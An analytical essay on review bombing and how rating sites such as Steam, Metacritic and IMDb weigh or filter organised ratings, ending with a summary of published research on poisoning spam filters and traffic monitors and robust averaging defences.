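Metacritic refuses early ratings instead of storing them, so no honest ratings have built up when the page opens, and an organised group can easily supply most of the first ones. If the site accepted ratings at once but hid the average for a week, honest ratings could dilute the group's, as with delayed votes on a forum. But buyers would then have no user score for a week instead of a day and a half.

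Even a short waiting period can hurt buyers if a game doesn't work, because it holds back warnings during the first rush of sales. *Cyberpunk 2077*, an example in Coronado-Blázquez's *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024), came out in 2020 with severe technical problems and received extremely poor user scores. Those scores were a useful warning to people about to buy it. Later updates fixed much of the game, and its user average rose to 7.1.

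### What the reviewers wrote

Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo studied the campaign against *The Last of Us Part II* in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021). On 1 August 2020 they collected 65,466 written reviews from Metacritic, with their scores, dates and usernames, and analysed the 51,120 in English. The study leaves out ratings without text, roughly half of the total, because Metacritic does not show them individually.

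The review dates allow a rough test of the waiting period. About a fifth of the English reviews appeared in the first two days, and the average score of all the English reviews was 5.0. If every review from those two days had been a zero, and a waiting period had made all those reviewers give up, the average would have been about 6.3. A typical user score on Metacritic is about 7, so even on these extreme assumptions the wait would have closed only about two thirds of the gap. The real gain would have been smaller, because some early reviews were favourable and determined reviewers could have come back later.

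Press reports attributed the campaign to anger at the game's two female leads, one of them a bodybuilder, and at its same-sex romance. To see how far the reviews matched this account, Cantone and his co-authors made a word list for each of four themes. They started each list with obvious terms, set aside the reviews that contained any of them, and searched the 2,000 most frequent words in the remaining reviews for more terms. They repeated this until they found no new ones. They labeled a review with a theme if it contained any word on that theme's list, so a review could have several labels.

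| Theme | Share of reviews | Average score | Scores of 0 or 1 | Scores of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 14% | 3.1 | 55% | 15% |
| LGBTQ subjects | 10% | 4.2 | 43% | 24% |
| Other people's opinions | 39% | 5.9 | 27% | 39% |
| The game itself, such as its plot or graphics | 71% | 5.1 | 34% | 30% |

Reviews that mentioned politics were the most hostile, but they were a minority. At most about a third of the reviews scoring zero or one used a political or LGBTQ term. The other reviewers may have disliked the game for other reasons, though Cantone and colleagues suspect that some hid their motives behind complaints about the plot. A larger share of the later zeros and ones discussed only the game itself. Cantone and colleagues suggest that the bombers had changed tactics, but more people had also had time to finish the game by then.

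The word lists are crude, so a review that condemns homophobia gets the same label as a homophobic one. The list for other people's opinions includes the fragment "scor" to catch complaints about ratings, but it also matches praise for the musical score.

### Counter-bombing

Most of the very low scores came in the first four to six days, and many very high ones followed over a longer period. Some reviewers who gave the game a 10 wrote that it did not deserve one but that they wanted to offset the unfair zeros. By the end, 37% of the English reviews had a score of 0 or 1, and 33% had a 10.

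The two camps were alike in other ways. About 79% of the English reviewers had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic by January 2021. Those who had reviewed something else wrote 20% of the zeros and 16% of the tens, but about a third of the sixes and sevens. Cantone and his co-authors found only 1,722 suspicious reviews, or 3.4%, by looking for signs such as usernames made only of digits, near-identical texts and the same word repeated several times in a row. This search would have missed skilful fakes, and Metacritic may already have deleted others.

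Counter-bombing, or posting tens to offset zeros, is an inefficient way to repair an average. If honest players would give a game 8, a zero is eight points too low and a ten is only two points too high, so it takes four tens to cancel one zero. The repaired average is also a worse measure of the game's quality, because it depends on how many people each side can recruit.

Common statistical remedies would not have helped much here. Leaving out every 0, 1 and 10 would have raised the average only from 5.0 to 5.4. The median, which normally resists extreme values, was 4. But so few people gave middling scores that about 6,800 more tens would have raised the median to 8 and the average only to 5.6. Users who had reviewed something else were slightly harsher than newcomers, so counting only their scores would have lowered the average to 4.6.

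Cantone and colleagues instead propose a jury, in which experienced users would judge other people's reviews and their verdicts would set how much each review counts. The site would choose the reviews, so jurors could not seek out their opponents' reviews. This would reduce the weight of insincere tens as well as insincere zeros, though nobody has tested it on this case, and jurors might still favour their own side. The other proposal is to let people rate a game before release and again afterwards, the opposite of what Rotten Tomatoes did. A surge of new accounts before anyone could play the game would be easier to recognise as organised. However, the site would have to keep the early scores clearly separate, or visitors would confuse them with the later ones, as they did on Rotten Tomatoes.

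### Recognising a bomb from its wording

If software could recognise insincere reviews from their text, a site could discount them without making anyone wait or buy anything. Coronado-Blázquez tried this on Metacritic's reviews of PC games from 1995 to 2023. He selected games with a critics' score at least 4 points above the user average on a ten-point scale, which gave 68 games with 52,863 reviews in English. He treated every review of those games with a score of 0 or 1 as part of a review bomb.

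His best model used the words in a review to calculate how likely it was to be a bomb. It was right 88% of the time, missing 27% of the bomb reviews and wrongly flagging 4% of the others. These rates imply that about 35% of the test reviews were bombs by his definition. In the 89 bombed Steam games that Ribeiro studied, only about 2.5% of reviews came from bomb periods. If bombs were that rare and the error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of the reviews the model flagged would not be bombs.

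A bigger problem is that the labels don't record whether reviews were organised or insincere. They include a furious customer's zero for a broken game but exclude a bomber's 2. The model therefore mainly shows that a review's wording can predict a very low score, which Metacritic already has. The words most typical of the supposed bombs included "money", "refund", "promise" and the names of particular companies, so many of these reviews could be ordinary customer complaints.

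Counter-bombing can also cause the first step to miss a campaign. After 40 days, the user score of *The Last of Us Part II*, one of the best-known targets of review bombing, was 5.7. That is 3.8 points below the critics' 9.5, so the game would not have met the 4-point rule even if it had been on PC.

### IMDb's hidden weights and a film with 99%

IMDb, a film database owned by Amazon, lets any registered user rate a title. It publishes a weighted average but not the weights, so a group cannot easily work out how to get around them. Outsiders also cannot tell how well the weighting works.

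These defences can leave one film with very different scores. *Melania*, a documentary about Melania Trump, opened on 30 January 2026. According to The Daily Beast's *Rotten Tomatoes Desperately Claims 'Impossible' Rating for 'Melania' Is Real*, it had 99% from verified ticket buyers on Rotten Tomatoes and 6% from critics. On IMDb it had 1.3 out of 10, with a notice that the site had detected "unusual voting activity". CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Speaks Out After Claims The Melania Doc's Score Was Rigged* (2026) put its score among unverified Rotten Tomatoes users at 29%.

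IMDb's lowest rating is 1, so an average of 1.3 means tens made up at most about 3% of the weighted vote. Either the weighting did little to offset the hostile votes, or the score would have been even closer to 1 without it.

Some observers suspected that bots had produced the 99%. Debunk.org, a group that monitors disinformation, examined more than 220 comments on Rotten Tomatoes and called their 97% approval "statistically impossible". It also noted that the accounts seemed to have only one review each. Neither point is strong evidence of fraud, because people who pay to see an admiring film about a political figure are mostly her supporters, and most reviewers of *The Last of Us Part II* also had only one review. Rotten Tomatoes' parent company denied any bot manipulation and said that the displayed reviews came from confirmed ticket buyers.

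The Daily Beast also cites a report that a religious group linked to the White House emailed supporters, encouraging them to buy tickets in bulk. Nobody has shown that this affected the ratings, but it points to a weakness of purchase checks. They hinder opponents much more than supporters, because opponents have to pay for something they want to fail, while supporters may be happy to buy a ticket anyway. The 99% is useful to people who resemble the film's buyers, but it does not show what the general public would think of the film.

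### Deleting the reviews

In 2021, Google removed roughly 100,000 reviews of the share-trading app Robinhood. The reviewers were protesting against the app's intervention in a wave of share trading driven by Reddit users, according to *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent* (Wirzburger, 2026).

Deleting reviews ends the distortion at once, however long old reviews count towards the rating. It works well only if the site correctly judges why people wrote them. A customer who could not make a trade on Robinhood had a complaint about the app's main function, which future customers had good reason to want to know about. Someone who had never used the app could leave the same one-star rating out of solidarity. If one in ten of the deleted reviews came from customers with such a complaint, Google removed 10,000 relevant warnings.

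Reviews that Steam excludes from its score at least stay on the site, where buyers can read them and researchers can check the company's judgement. When a site deletes reviews, outsiders can no longer sample them to see how many complaints were sincere.

Google and Amazon reserve the right to delete reviews and ban users for offences such as "rating manipulation" or "inauthentic content". Wirzburger found no clear criteria for when they do so, and sees such policies as a threat to legitimate protest. He accepts that the vagueness is partly meant to stop people from evading the rules. But it also means that an honest customer who joins a wave of complaints can't tell in advance whether their review will be deleted.

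## Helldivers 2 and the cost of ignoring a crowd, 2024 to 2026

The protest over *Helldivers 2* is better documented than the one against Robinhood because Steam kept the reviews and journalists noted the score every few hours. We can use these records to estimate what a score that changed more slowly would have shown, and to whom the difference would have mattered.

### Three days in May

Sony began selling *Helldivers 2* on Steam on 8 February 2024. Sony had told customers they would need an account on its online service, the PlayStation Network (PSN), but the developer, Arrowhead, switched the requirement off at launch because of technical problems. Johan Pilestedt, Arrowhead's chief executive, later said that he had made this decision and that the studio had not talked about the requirement enough.

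On Friday 3 May Sony announced that the exemption would end. New players would have to link an account from 6 May and existing players by 4 June, according to Sony Interactive Entertainment's notice. Sony's stated reason, quoted by PlayStation Universe, was that linked accounts let it ban abusive players and let those players appeal.

For most owners this meant a few minutes of inconvenience. But Steam had sold the game in many countries where Sony did not offer PSN accounts. Owners there would have to give up the game or register an account under a country where they did not live, and Game World Observer reports that they worried Sony would ban them for registering that way.

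Daily Steam reviews were 95% negative on Friday, 96% on Saturday and 98% on Sunday, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Helldivers 2 Steam reviews see a huge positive turn*. During the weekend the game also went off sale in 177 countries and territories, including Egypt, Nigeria and the Philippines. Steam reportedly gave refunds to people who had played for more than 200 hours, although its usual limit is two hours of play. GamesRadar+'s *Helldivers 2 Steam rating nosedives* quotes an Arrowhead community manager who encouraged the protest, saying that reviews and refunds gave the studio "more pull in the discussions with Sony".

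On Monday 6 May, still Sunday evening in America, Sony dropped the plan. Engadget's *Sony quickly backs down on Helldivers 2 PSN requirement for PC players* quotes Sony as saying "we’ve heard your feedback". Sony did not say how much the reviews had mattered compared with refunds, lost sales and press coverage. Pilestedt gave the players much of the credit and said their willpower had impressed him.

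The game remained off sale in many countries, although Engadget had presumed that it would now stay on sale everywhere. PC Gamer's *Helldivers 2 remains delisted in 177 countries and territories* reported that Pilestedt was still pressing Sony and Valve to undo the restriction. A week after the reversal, GamerBraves found that the list of blocked countries had grown to include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Steam's support staff told a customer that the publisher had made the decision, according to 80 Level's *Helldivers 2 Is Still Delisted on Steam, Sony Is Behind It*.

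### Why the counts disagree

Reported totals of negative reviews range from about 100,000 to almost 400,000. Much of the difference comes from timing, since the total was still rising by tens of thousands a day. But some reports from the same stage of the protest also differ. GamesRadar+ counted just over 144,000 negative reviews in two days, while PC Gamer's *Steam review bombing is gaming's most powerful method of protest* gave 200,000 in less than 48 hours.

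GamesRadar+ and PC Gamer were probably counting different sets of reviews. Steam's score leaves out reviews by people who activated a game with a product key, but a tracking site can include them. In November 2024 Steam based the game's score on 672,354 reviews. The following month PC Gamer put the total at 938,882, about 40% more. Adding 40% to GamesRadar+'s 144,000 gives about 202,000, which is close to PC Gamer's figure for the same two days.

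The later counts fit the same explanation. Video Games Chronicle reported roughly 218,000 negative reviews on 7 May, and 40% more than that is about 305,000. VideoGamer's *Helldivers 2 gets review bombed yet again* gives "over 300,000", and Game World Observer reported 330,000, citing SteamDB. VideoGamer's *Helldivers 2 community floods Steam with over 200,000 positive reviews* gives the highest count, close to 400,000, which may include negative reviews from before the protest.

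Reports also disagree about the game's earlier Steam label. PC Gamer gives "Overwhelmingly Positive", Game World Observer "Very Positive", and Insider Gaming's *Helldivers 2 Steam Reviews Drop to 'Mixed' Over PSN Linking Controversy* "Mostly Positive". The percentages support "Very Positive". About a month after launch, Tech4Gamers' *Helldivers 2 Has Accumulated 200K Positive Steam Reviews* reported that 49,814 of the 267,000 reviews on SteamDB were negative, so about 81% were positive. On the first day of the protest, MeinMMO reported that 83% of all reviews and 80% of those from the last 30 days were positive.

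### What a slower score would have shown

GamesRadar+ recorded both of Steam's review scores at the same moment. The overall score, based on almost 470,000 reviews, was "Mixed", while the score for the last 30 days, based on 190,000 reviews, was "Overwhelmingly Negative". The 144,000 negative reviews from the previous two days made up 31% of all reviews and 76% of those from the last 30 days.

That leaves about 326,000 other reviews in the lifetime score. If 83% of them were positive, the lifetime score was about 58%, close to the 57% TechRaptor reported that weekend. If 80% of the other reviews in the 30-day window were positive, the recent score was about 19%, matching the low VideoGamer reported. Game World Observer later reported a recent score of 14%.

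The table uses the same figures to estimate what other kinds of average would have shown after two days. The day-weighted row assumes 28 days at 80%, followed by Video Games Chronicle's percentages for Friday and Saturday.

| Average | Score after two days | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled window, 7 days | 6% | Overwhelmingly Negative |
| Pooled window, 30 days | 19% | Overwhelmingly Negative |
| Lifetime, with 326,000 earlier reviews | 58% | Mixed |
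| Lifetime, with 775,000 earlier reviews | 70% | Mostly Positive |
| Day-weighted average, 30 days | 75% | Mostly Positive |

For its lifetime score to stay at 70%, the game would therefore have needed about 775,000 earlier reviews, more than twice as many as it had. Even if it had started at 85%, it would have needed 672,000. The protest was also still going, and with 218,000 negative reviews, a game that started at 83% would need almost 1.2 million earlier reviews to stay at 70%.

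So much inertia would have made the score slow to reflect a real decline in the game. Outside the protest, the game was getting about 1,500 reviews a day. If it had 775,000 reviews and then became worse, the lifetime score would take about 17 months at that rate to show half of the decline.

If the game had been at 85% in the preceding weeks, the day-weighted average with a halfway time of only 15 days would have stayed higher, at almost 80%. By the end of Sunday it would have fallen to 72%, still "Mostly Positive". A fourth day like the first three would have taken it just below 70%, so even this average would have changed its label if Sony had held out until Tuesday.

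### A buyer in Cairo

Under Sony's announced policy, someone in Egypt who bought the game on 4 May, before it went off sale there, would have lost access within a month unless they registered in another country. A day-weighted score of 75% would have made the game look ordinary and fairly popular to a prospective buyer. Steam's actual labels gave that buyer a strong reason to read the reviews and find out what was wrong.

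The warning also had to come quickly, because the score could help new buyers in Egypt for only a day or two before the game went off sale there. An average that takes 15 days to get halfway to a new level is too slow to warn them in time. Sony's notice was also on the game's Steam page, but a buyer would have had to find it and know that PSN did not cover their country.

Steam's recent score of 19% would have badly misled players who could easily meet the PSN account requirement. An American who already had an account, for example, could expect to enjoy the game as much as before. Game World Observer notes that American players supported the protest even though they had no trouble creating accounts. In PC Gamer's view, the people who posted the negative reviews did not believe that *Helldivers 2* was a bad game.

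No single average could have been accurate for both groups of buyers. If a tenth of potential buyers lived in excluded countries and would all be unhappy, and 80% of the others would be happy, the accurate overall score would be 72%. The day-weighted average would also have shown 72% on Sunday evening, which is eight points too low for most buyers and 72 points too high for the rest. The site would have had to give the two groups different scores, or at least tell buyers in the excluded countries about the account rule.

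### Operation Clean Up

Players had agreed to change their reviews back if Sony reversed its decision. On 6 May moderators of the game's subreddit announced "Operation Clean Up" in the style of the game's mission orders. Reviews were 80% positive that day and 94% positive the next. PC Gamer reported that more than 70,000 players had already changed their reviews from negative to positive and the overall label was back to "Mostly Positive".

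The formulas for memory length assume that an old rating never changes and loses influence only when it ages out of the average or newer ratings dilute it. Steam lets people edit their reviews, which can raise a score much faster. Starting from GamesRadar+'s snapshot, bringing the lifetime score back to 70% would have required about 58,000 reviews changed from negative to positive, or about 195,000 new positive reviews. At 1,500 a day, the new reviews would have taken 130 days, even if nobody posted a negative one.

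In a lifetime average, the penalty normally lasts for years after a company gives in, so giving in quickly does little to improve its score. Editing also let the *Helldivers* players promise to remove most of the penalty at once, though each player decided individually whether to keep that promise. PlayStation LifeStyle quotes a reviewer who refused to change his review until Sony put the game back on sale in the excluded countries.

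Many others also left their reviews unchanged. In November 2024 the game's Steam page showed 73% positive reviews, which means about 181,000 were negative. Some 55,000 of these probably dated from before the protest, so at most 126,000 came from the protest or later. If Video Games Chronicle's count of 218,000 used the same set of reviews as Steam's score, then at least about 90,000 protesters had edited or deleted their reviews by then, and as many as 126,000 may not have.

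By that point, the score from the last 30 days had recovered completely, with 91% of 4,755 reviews positive. At that rate, the lifetime score would have taken another seven and a half years to reach 80%, and it still had the label "Mostly Positive" in August 2026. The protest was not the only cause, because players also criticised later versions of the game.

The score stayed low, which also suggests that Valve did not exclude the protest as off-topic, even though an account requirement resembles the copy protection and licence changes that Valve classed as off-topic in 2019. Valve may have treated this requirement differently because it would have stopped some customers from playing at all.

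### Baldur's Gate 3 and an awards speech

A long memory did no such harm when a crowd turned on *Baldur's Gate 3* in December 2024. Swen Vincke, the head of its developer, Larian Studios, presented the Game of the Year prize at The Game Awards on 12 December and predicted in his speech that a future winner would come from a studio that did not chase sales targets. The prize went to *Astro Bot*, and some fans of *Black Myth: Wukong*, a Chinese nominee, took the speech as an insult. Because *Astro Bot* was not on Steam, they posted negative reviews of Vincke's game instead (Push Square, 2024).

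In *Chinese gamers «attacked» Baldur's Gate 3 on Steam*, Panchenko (2024) counted more than 700 such reviews and suggested that a poor translation of the speech may have contributed. The game had over 623,000 ratings. When it passed 500,000, 96% were positive, according to 80 Level's *Baldur's Gate 3 Steam Reviews Reached 500,000*. If that share still held, 700 negative reviews would have lowered it by about a tenth of a percentage point. It would have taken about 6,600 negative reviews to change the label from "Overwhelmingly Positive" to "Very Positive".

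The 30-day score was easier to shift, but 700 negative reviews would have pulled it below 80% only if the window held fewer than 3,500 other reviews. Push Square saw an even larger rise in positive reviews after the speech. Ignoring this crowd did buyers no harm, because an awards speech does not affect anyone's enjoyment of the game.

### Scores by language

In 2025 Valve began calculating separate review scores for each language. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* links the change to the *Baldur's Gate 3* episode. But Valve said the reason was that bad translations, unfamiliar cultural references or poor network connections could give customers in different regions very different experiences of the same game. A language gets its own score if the game has at least 2,000 reviews in total and at least 200 written reviews in that language.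 Users can switch back to the overall score in their settings.

If all the hostile reviews of *Baldur's Gate 3* were in Chinese, this system would have kept them out of the score that English readers see. Chinese readers would have had less protection than before, because fewer other reviews would dilute the hostile ones. If a game has 200 reviews in one language, 80% of them positive, only 29 more negative reviews would push its score in that language below 70%. PCGamesN says a determined group could also write its reviews in English. PC Gamer warns that the scores might encourage rivalry between regions.

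Separate scores for each language would not have filtered out the *Helldivers 2* protest, since people joined it from all over the world. They would not have helped excluded buyers much either, because language doesn't reliably indicate country. A buyer in the Philippines who reads reviews in English sees a score that includes reviews by American players, who could all get a PSN account. An Estonian buyer might find no Estonian score.

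The new system has nevertheless changed what buyers see. In August 2026 Steam rated *Helldivers 2* "Very Positive" on 630,251 English reviews but only "Mostly Positive" on 832,720 reviews in all languages. An English reader who never changes the setting no longer sees this difference. Two months earlier, Vaporlens' *HELLDIVERS™ 2 Review Summary* had reported that 75% of a larger set of reviews were positive. If the same percentage applied to Steam's count, at most about 60% of the reviews in other languages were positive, compared with at least 80% of those in English. The totals don't show how much of this gap comes from the account dispute and how much from translations or server connections.

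### When the complaint is about the game

In spring 2026 *Helldivers 2* had another wave of negative reviews, this time over the quality of the game. Windows Central's *You had lightning in a bottle* reported that only 38% of 10,169 recent reviews were positive. Players complained about persistent bugs, confusing changes to weapons and a lack of rewards for experienced players. One update gave players' armoured suits more health but made some enemies' attacks better at piercing armour, which cancelled out much of the improvement. The article calls this review bombing too, but its writer had played for more than 700 hours and largely agreed with the complaints.

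These reviews were useful to buyers but barely changed the lifetime score. If the usual level was 75%, about 10,000 reviews that were 38% positive lowered a score based on more than 800,000 by less than half a point. Two years earlier, the account protest had lowered the same score by about 25 points in two days. Because the lifetime score reflects how many people complain, whatever they complain about, it moved more than fifty times as far for a rule that never took effect as for a real decline in the game.

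The 30-day score worked well here. It showed buyers the slump, and by August it was "Very Positive" again, based on 3,193 reviews. In the summer of 2024 it had also fallen to 46% after an unpopular balance update, then risen to 91% by November, after Arrowhead published a plan of changes. A day-weighted average would also have shown both declines, since they lasted for weeks.

The game received three times as many reviews during the 2026 slump as in the 30 days before Steam's August figures, and most of them were negative. Software that measures only volume and negativity could easily misclassify the slump as a campaign, because finding out that the reviews were about the game required reading them.

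### A forecast or a protest

In his July 2026 essay on review bombing, Wirzburger argues that platforms confuse dissent with harm. He says they welcome reviews that make buying easier but treat collective complaints as misbehaviour because those complaints raise topics companies would rather avoid. For some customers, the way a company treats its workers affects whether they want its products, so a platform that labels a complaint about this "off-topic" is deciding for them what counts as part of a purchase.

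He accepts that some campaigns are abusive and that platforms need to act on harassment and false information. He wants platforms to set either clear boundaries that protesters can stay within or permissive ones that allow most protests, and to be more open about how they decide. His position would let platforms discount some hostile reviews, provided users know why.

Valve's rules serve the narrower aim of predicting whether a buyer will be happy. On this view, 200,000 people who enjoy a game but object to its publisher make the score less accurate when they vote it down. PC Gamer's article on the *Helldivers* weekend describes how the writer's friends had avoided great games whose scores were low for a few weeks because of an update that nobody now remembers.

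But Valve's view leaves room for some protests. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Responds To Steam 'Review Bombs' With New Histograms* quotes Valve conceding that people who review-bomb a game are "fulfilling the goal of User Reviews", because they tell others why not to buy it. The two sides mostly disagree about complaints that predict whether some buyers will be happy with a game, but not whether others will. Cantone and colleagues' distinction between judgements of fact and judgements of value is useful here. PSN was unavailable in Egypt, a fact that Valve could have checked and shown to every Egyptian buyer. Whether it is wrong to add an account requirement after people have paid is a question of value, on which buyers will differ.

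Knowing where reviewers live can help separate these groups. A study by Will Payne, summarised in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Dr. Will Payne Examines Consequences of Review Bombing* (2024), uses the location and timing of Yelp and Google Maps reviews to track how the area a business's reviewers come from changes during a controversy. A restaurant review from the other end of the country is less likely to come from a regular customer. For *Helldivers 2*, a reviewer's country would have shown whether the account rule threatened their own access, but not whether buyers elsewhere cared about how the affected players were treated.

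How slowly a score should change depends on which of these purposes it serves. A score meant to predict a buyer's satisfaction should cover about as long a period as the product stays the same. *Baldur's Gate 3* was still much the same game after the awards, so several months of old reviews remained informative. A single update could change *Helldivers 2*, and reviews from the previous year were a poor guide to the current game. For either game, day-weighting or a short waiting rule would filter out a crowd that loses interest within days.

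Protesters need the score to fall at once and to recover soon after the company gives in. A score pooled over the last 7 days would suit them best. It would have shown 6% after two days, and the hostile reviews would all have dropped out within a week of the last one, without anybody having to edit them. A lifetime average does both badly once a game has a million reviews, because even a large crowd barely moves it and any damage lasts for years.

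For *Helldivers 2*, the two purposes also affected each other. In hindsight, a score that stayed at 75% would have been a better forecast for most buyers, because Sony dropped the requirement and the game remained as good as before. But Sony may have dropped it partly because the score collapsed. If a steadier score had reduced the pressure enough for Sony to enforce the requirement, players in the excluded countries would have lost the game, and 75% would have been a very poor forecast for them.

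Valve could keep protests out of the main score and show them in a separate counter, with the reason beside it. This would inform buyers better, because they could judge whether the complaint mattered to them. But PC Gamer argues that players would not bother to protest in a less visible part of Steam, since companies respond only because the main score affects sales. A separate counter might therefore have left Sony with little reason to change its mind.

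## Learning algorithms under poisoned feedback, 2008 to 2025

Valve's staff read reviews before they decide whether a protest counts towards a game's review score. People rarely check the messages this way when a model trains on thousands of them a day, so researchers have looked for ways to limit poisoning automatically. Several of the defences they have tested since 2008 do not slow the model's response to honest users.

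### A spam filter and 101 emails

SpamBayes, a free email filter with more than 700,000 downloads, learned from mail labelled as spam or legitimate. It gave each word a score between 0 and 1. A word that appeared in a fraction p of the spam and a fraction q of the legitimate mail had a raw score of p/(p + q). The filter moved the scores of rare words towards a preset value, much as adding imaginary ratings steadies a new product's score. It then combined the scores of the words in a new message that best distinguished spam from legitimate mail, and labelled the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

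In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that regularly retrains its spam filter on all its incoming mail. An attacker sends it messages full of ordinary vocabulary. The organisation correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 10,000 training messages, 101 of these emails (about 1%) were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, at which point most users would be better off without it.

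The attack emails made up 2% of the messages but about 86% of the words, roughly 6.4 times as many as all the original mail contained. Their share was even higher for rare words. If a word appears in 2 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, 100 attack emails containing it raise its raw spam score from 0 to 0.98. For a word that appears in half of the legitimate mail and a tenth of the spam, the score rises only from 0.17 to 0.19.

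Keeping ten times as much mail of both kinds on file would not have protected the rare word much, since the same 100 emails would still raise its score to 0.83. The filter would also take ten times as long to learn the vocabulary of a new customer or project.

The defence that worked is called Reject On Negative Impact. For each incoming message, it trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the new one, and compares their performance on 50 further messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new message if, on average, adding it makes the filter significantly worse. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every attack email in the test without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam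 messages.

Nelson and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary, and the defence failed against a narrower attack. In that attack, the attacker tries to block one future email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by sending messages that contain words likely to appear in it. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, 300 messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails. The impact test missed these messages because they did little harm to the filter's accuracy on the mail used for checking.

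Another defence reset the cut-offs between spam, unsure and legitimate to suit the poisoned data. This stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all real spam in the unsure category, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail.

An impact test scores new input by how well it agrees with old input, so a review site would need to use it carefully. If an update breaks a game, the first honest complaints make a model worse at predicting the earlier praise, and the test could reject them as harmful. To prevent this, the site would have to keep adding recent ratings it knows to be genuine.

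### Poisoning a traffic monitor week by week

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a learning system that had to keep up with changing data. The system monitored an internet backbone for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset, and raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from those patterns.

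The monitor had a short memory, because it retrained every week on only the previous week's traffic. It also had a gate, a rule that kept traffic it had flagged as abnormal out of the training data. The attacker added traffic to the route he planned to flood later, so that the monitor would learn to classify surges there as normal.

Without poisoning, about 4% of simulated floods escaped detection. That share rose to 28% after one week of poisoning that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach 50% in a single week.

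A slower attack, which raised traffic by only 5% each week, reached the same 50% escape rate in three weeks. Those increases compound to about 16%, not much less than the increase in the one-week attack. When traffic rose by 15% each week, more than 70% of floods escaped after three weeks. The monitor at first rejected more of the added traffic on this faster schedule, but after a month the poisoning had made it less accurate and the rejection rate fell. On the slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% throughout.

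These multi-week results come from artificial traffic with no long-term trend. The six months of real data varied so much that the monitor didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues note that drift in normal traffic is hard to tell from poisoning, so the artificial data should have made the monitor's task easier, but the patient attack still worked.

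### Why a gate does not stop a patient attack

An attacker can get past a gate by moving the estimate in small steps. Suppose a learner has an estimate of 8 on a ten-point scale, a step size of 0.1, and a gate that accepts only inputs within 0.5 of the current estimate. A group that supplies all the input submits 7.5, which moves the estimate to 7.95, and then 7.45, which moves it to 7.90. If the group keeps submitting inputs 0.5 below the current estimate, each one passes the gate and lowers the estimate by 0.05, so after 40 updates the estimate is 6.

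Without the gate, the group could have pushed the estimate below 6 in three updates by submitting zeros, so the gate does slow the attack. But when the group leaves and honest users return with ratings of 8, the gate rejects all their ratings because they are 2 points from the estimate. The gated learner therefore never recovers, whereas an ordinary exponential average would recover half the drop in seven updates. The gate would also reject honest ratings if opinion really changed by more than half a point at once.

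The gate works better if honest users keep contributing. If they all submit 8, a group with 20% of the input can hold the estimate only about 0.125 away from 8, because the honest ratings keep pulling it back. With 40% of the input, the distance is about 0.33, and four hostile ratings in a row are then enough to push the estimate more than 0.5 away, after which the gate rejects the honest majority's ratings. This lockout would usually happen within a few hundred ratings.

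A smaller step size makes the attack harder. With a step size of 0.01, the group would need 34 hostile ratings in a row to cover the same distance, which is extremely unlikely for a group with 40% of the input. However, the learner also takes about ten times as long to follow honest changes small enough to pass the gate.

A gate becomes much stronger if the learner never forgets. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, analysed a detector that averages all the data it has ever accepted and rejects anything more than a distance R from that average. It starts with N honest points. Even if the attacker supplies all the later data, moving the average by a distance D takes at least

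M = N(e^(D/R) − 1)

hostile points. The reason is that each accepted point makes the average harder to move. If the detector starts with 1,000 honest points and R is 0.5, moving it by 2 takes about 53,600 hostile points, compared with 40 for the gated learner with a constant step size. Every further half point multiplies the size of the accumulated data by e, or about 2.7.

The same property makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in the data. Nelson points out that it adapts less and less as data accumulates, which makes it considerably less useful. A long-running detector would suit something that hardly changes, but not a network whose traffic shifts from month to month.

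### Averages that resist extreme input

For the traffic monitor, Rubinstein and his co-authors kept the weekly retraining but changed how the software measures variation. Ordinary PCA finds the patterns with the greatest variance. Because variance squares each deviation from the mean, a few large surges can dominate it. Their version, Antidote, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60, the standard deviation is about 22, but the median absolute deviation is 1.

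Antidote also sets its alarm level from medians and assumes that large departures from the usual pattern are more common than the original method assumed. In Nelson's account of the one-week tests, raising traffic by 10% badly degraded the original monitor's ability to separate floods from normal traffic but affected Antidote only slightly. The two performed similarly on clean data. Since both retrain weekly, Antidote gained this protection without a longer memory. Rubinstein and colleagues also report that Antidote rejected more of the contaminated training data than the original monitor did.

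Statisticians measure a method's resistance to corrupted data by its breakdown point, the fraction of the data an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. An ordinary mean has a breakdown point of essentially zero, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it any distance. The median absolute deviation has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible.

Ratings have fixed limits, which reduces the damage a single rating can do, but the choice of average still matters. The following table uses ten ratings from 0 to 10. The middle column is based on ratings of 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 from seven honest users, plus three hostile zeros. The last column is based on ratings of 7, 8, 8 and 9 from four honest users, plus six hostile zeros. The honest mean is 8 in both cases. The trimmed mean leaves out the three lowest and three highest ratings, and the account cap counts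 each account only once.

| Method | Three hostile ratings | Six hostile ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Median | 7.5 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean with account cap, all zeros from one account | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Mean with account cap, each zero from a different account | 5.6 | 3.2 |

With three hostile ratings, the median and the trimmed mean stay within half a point of the honest mean. A group that supplies 30% of the ratings for years moves the median no more than one that does so for a week. An exponential average responds slowly, but it eventually reflects the group's full share of the ratings.

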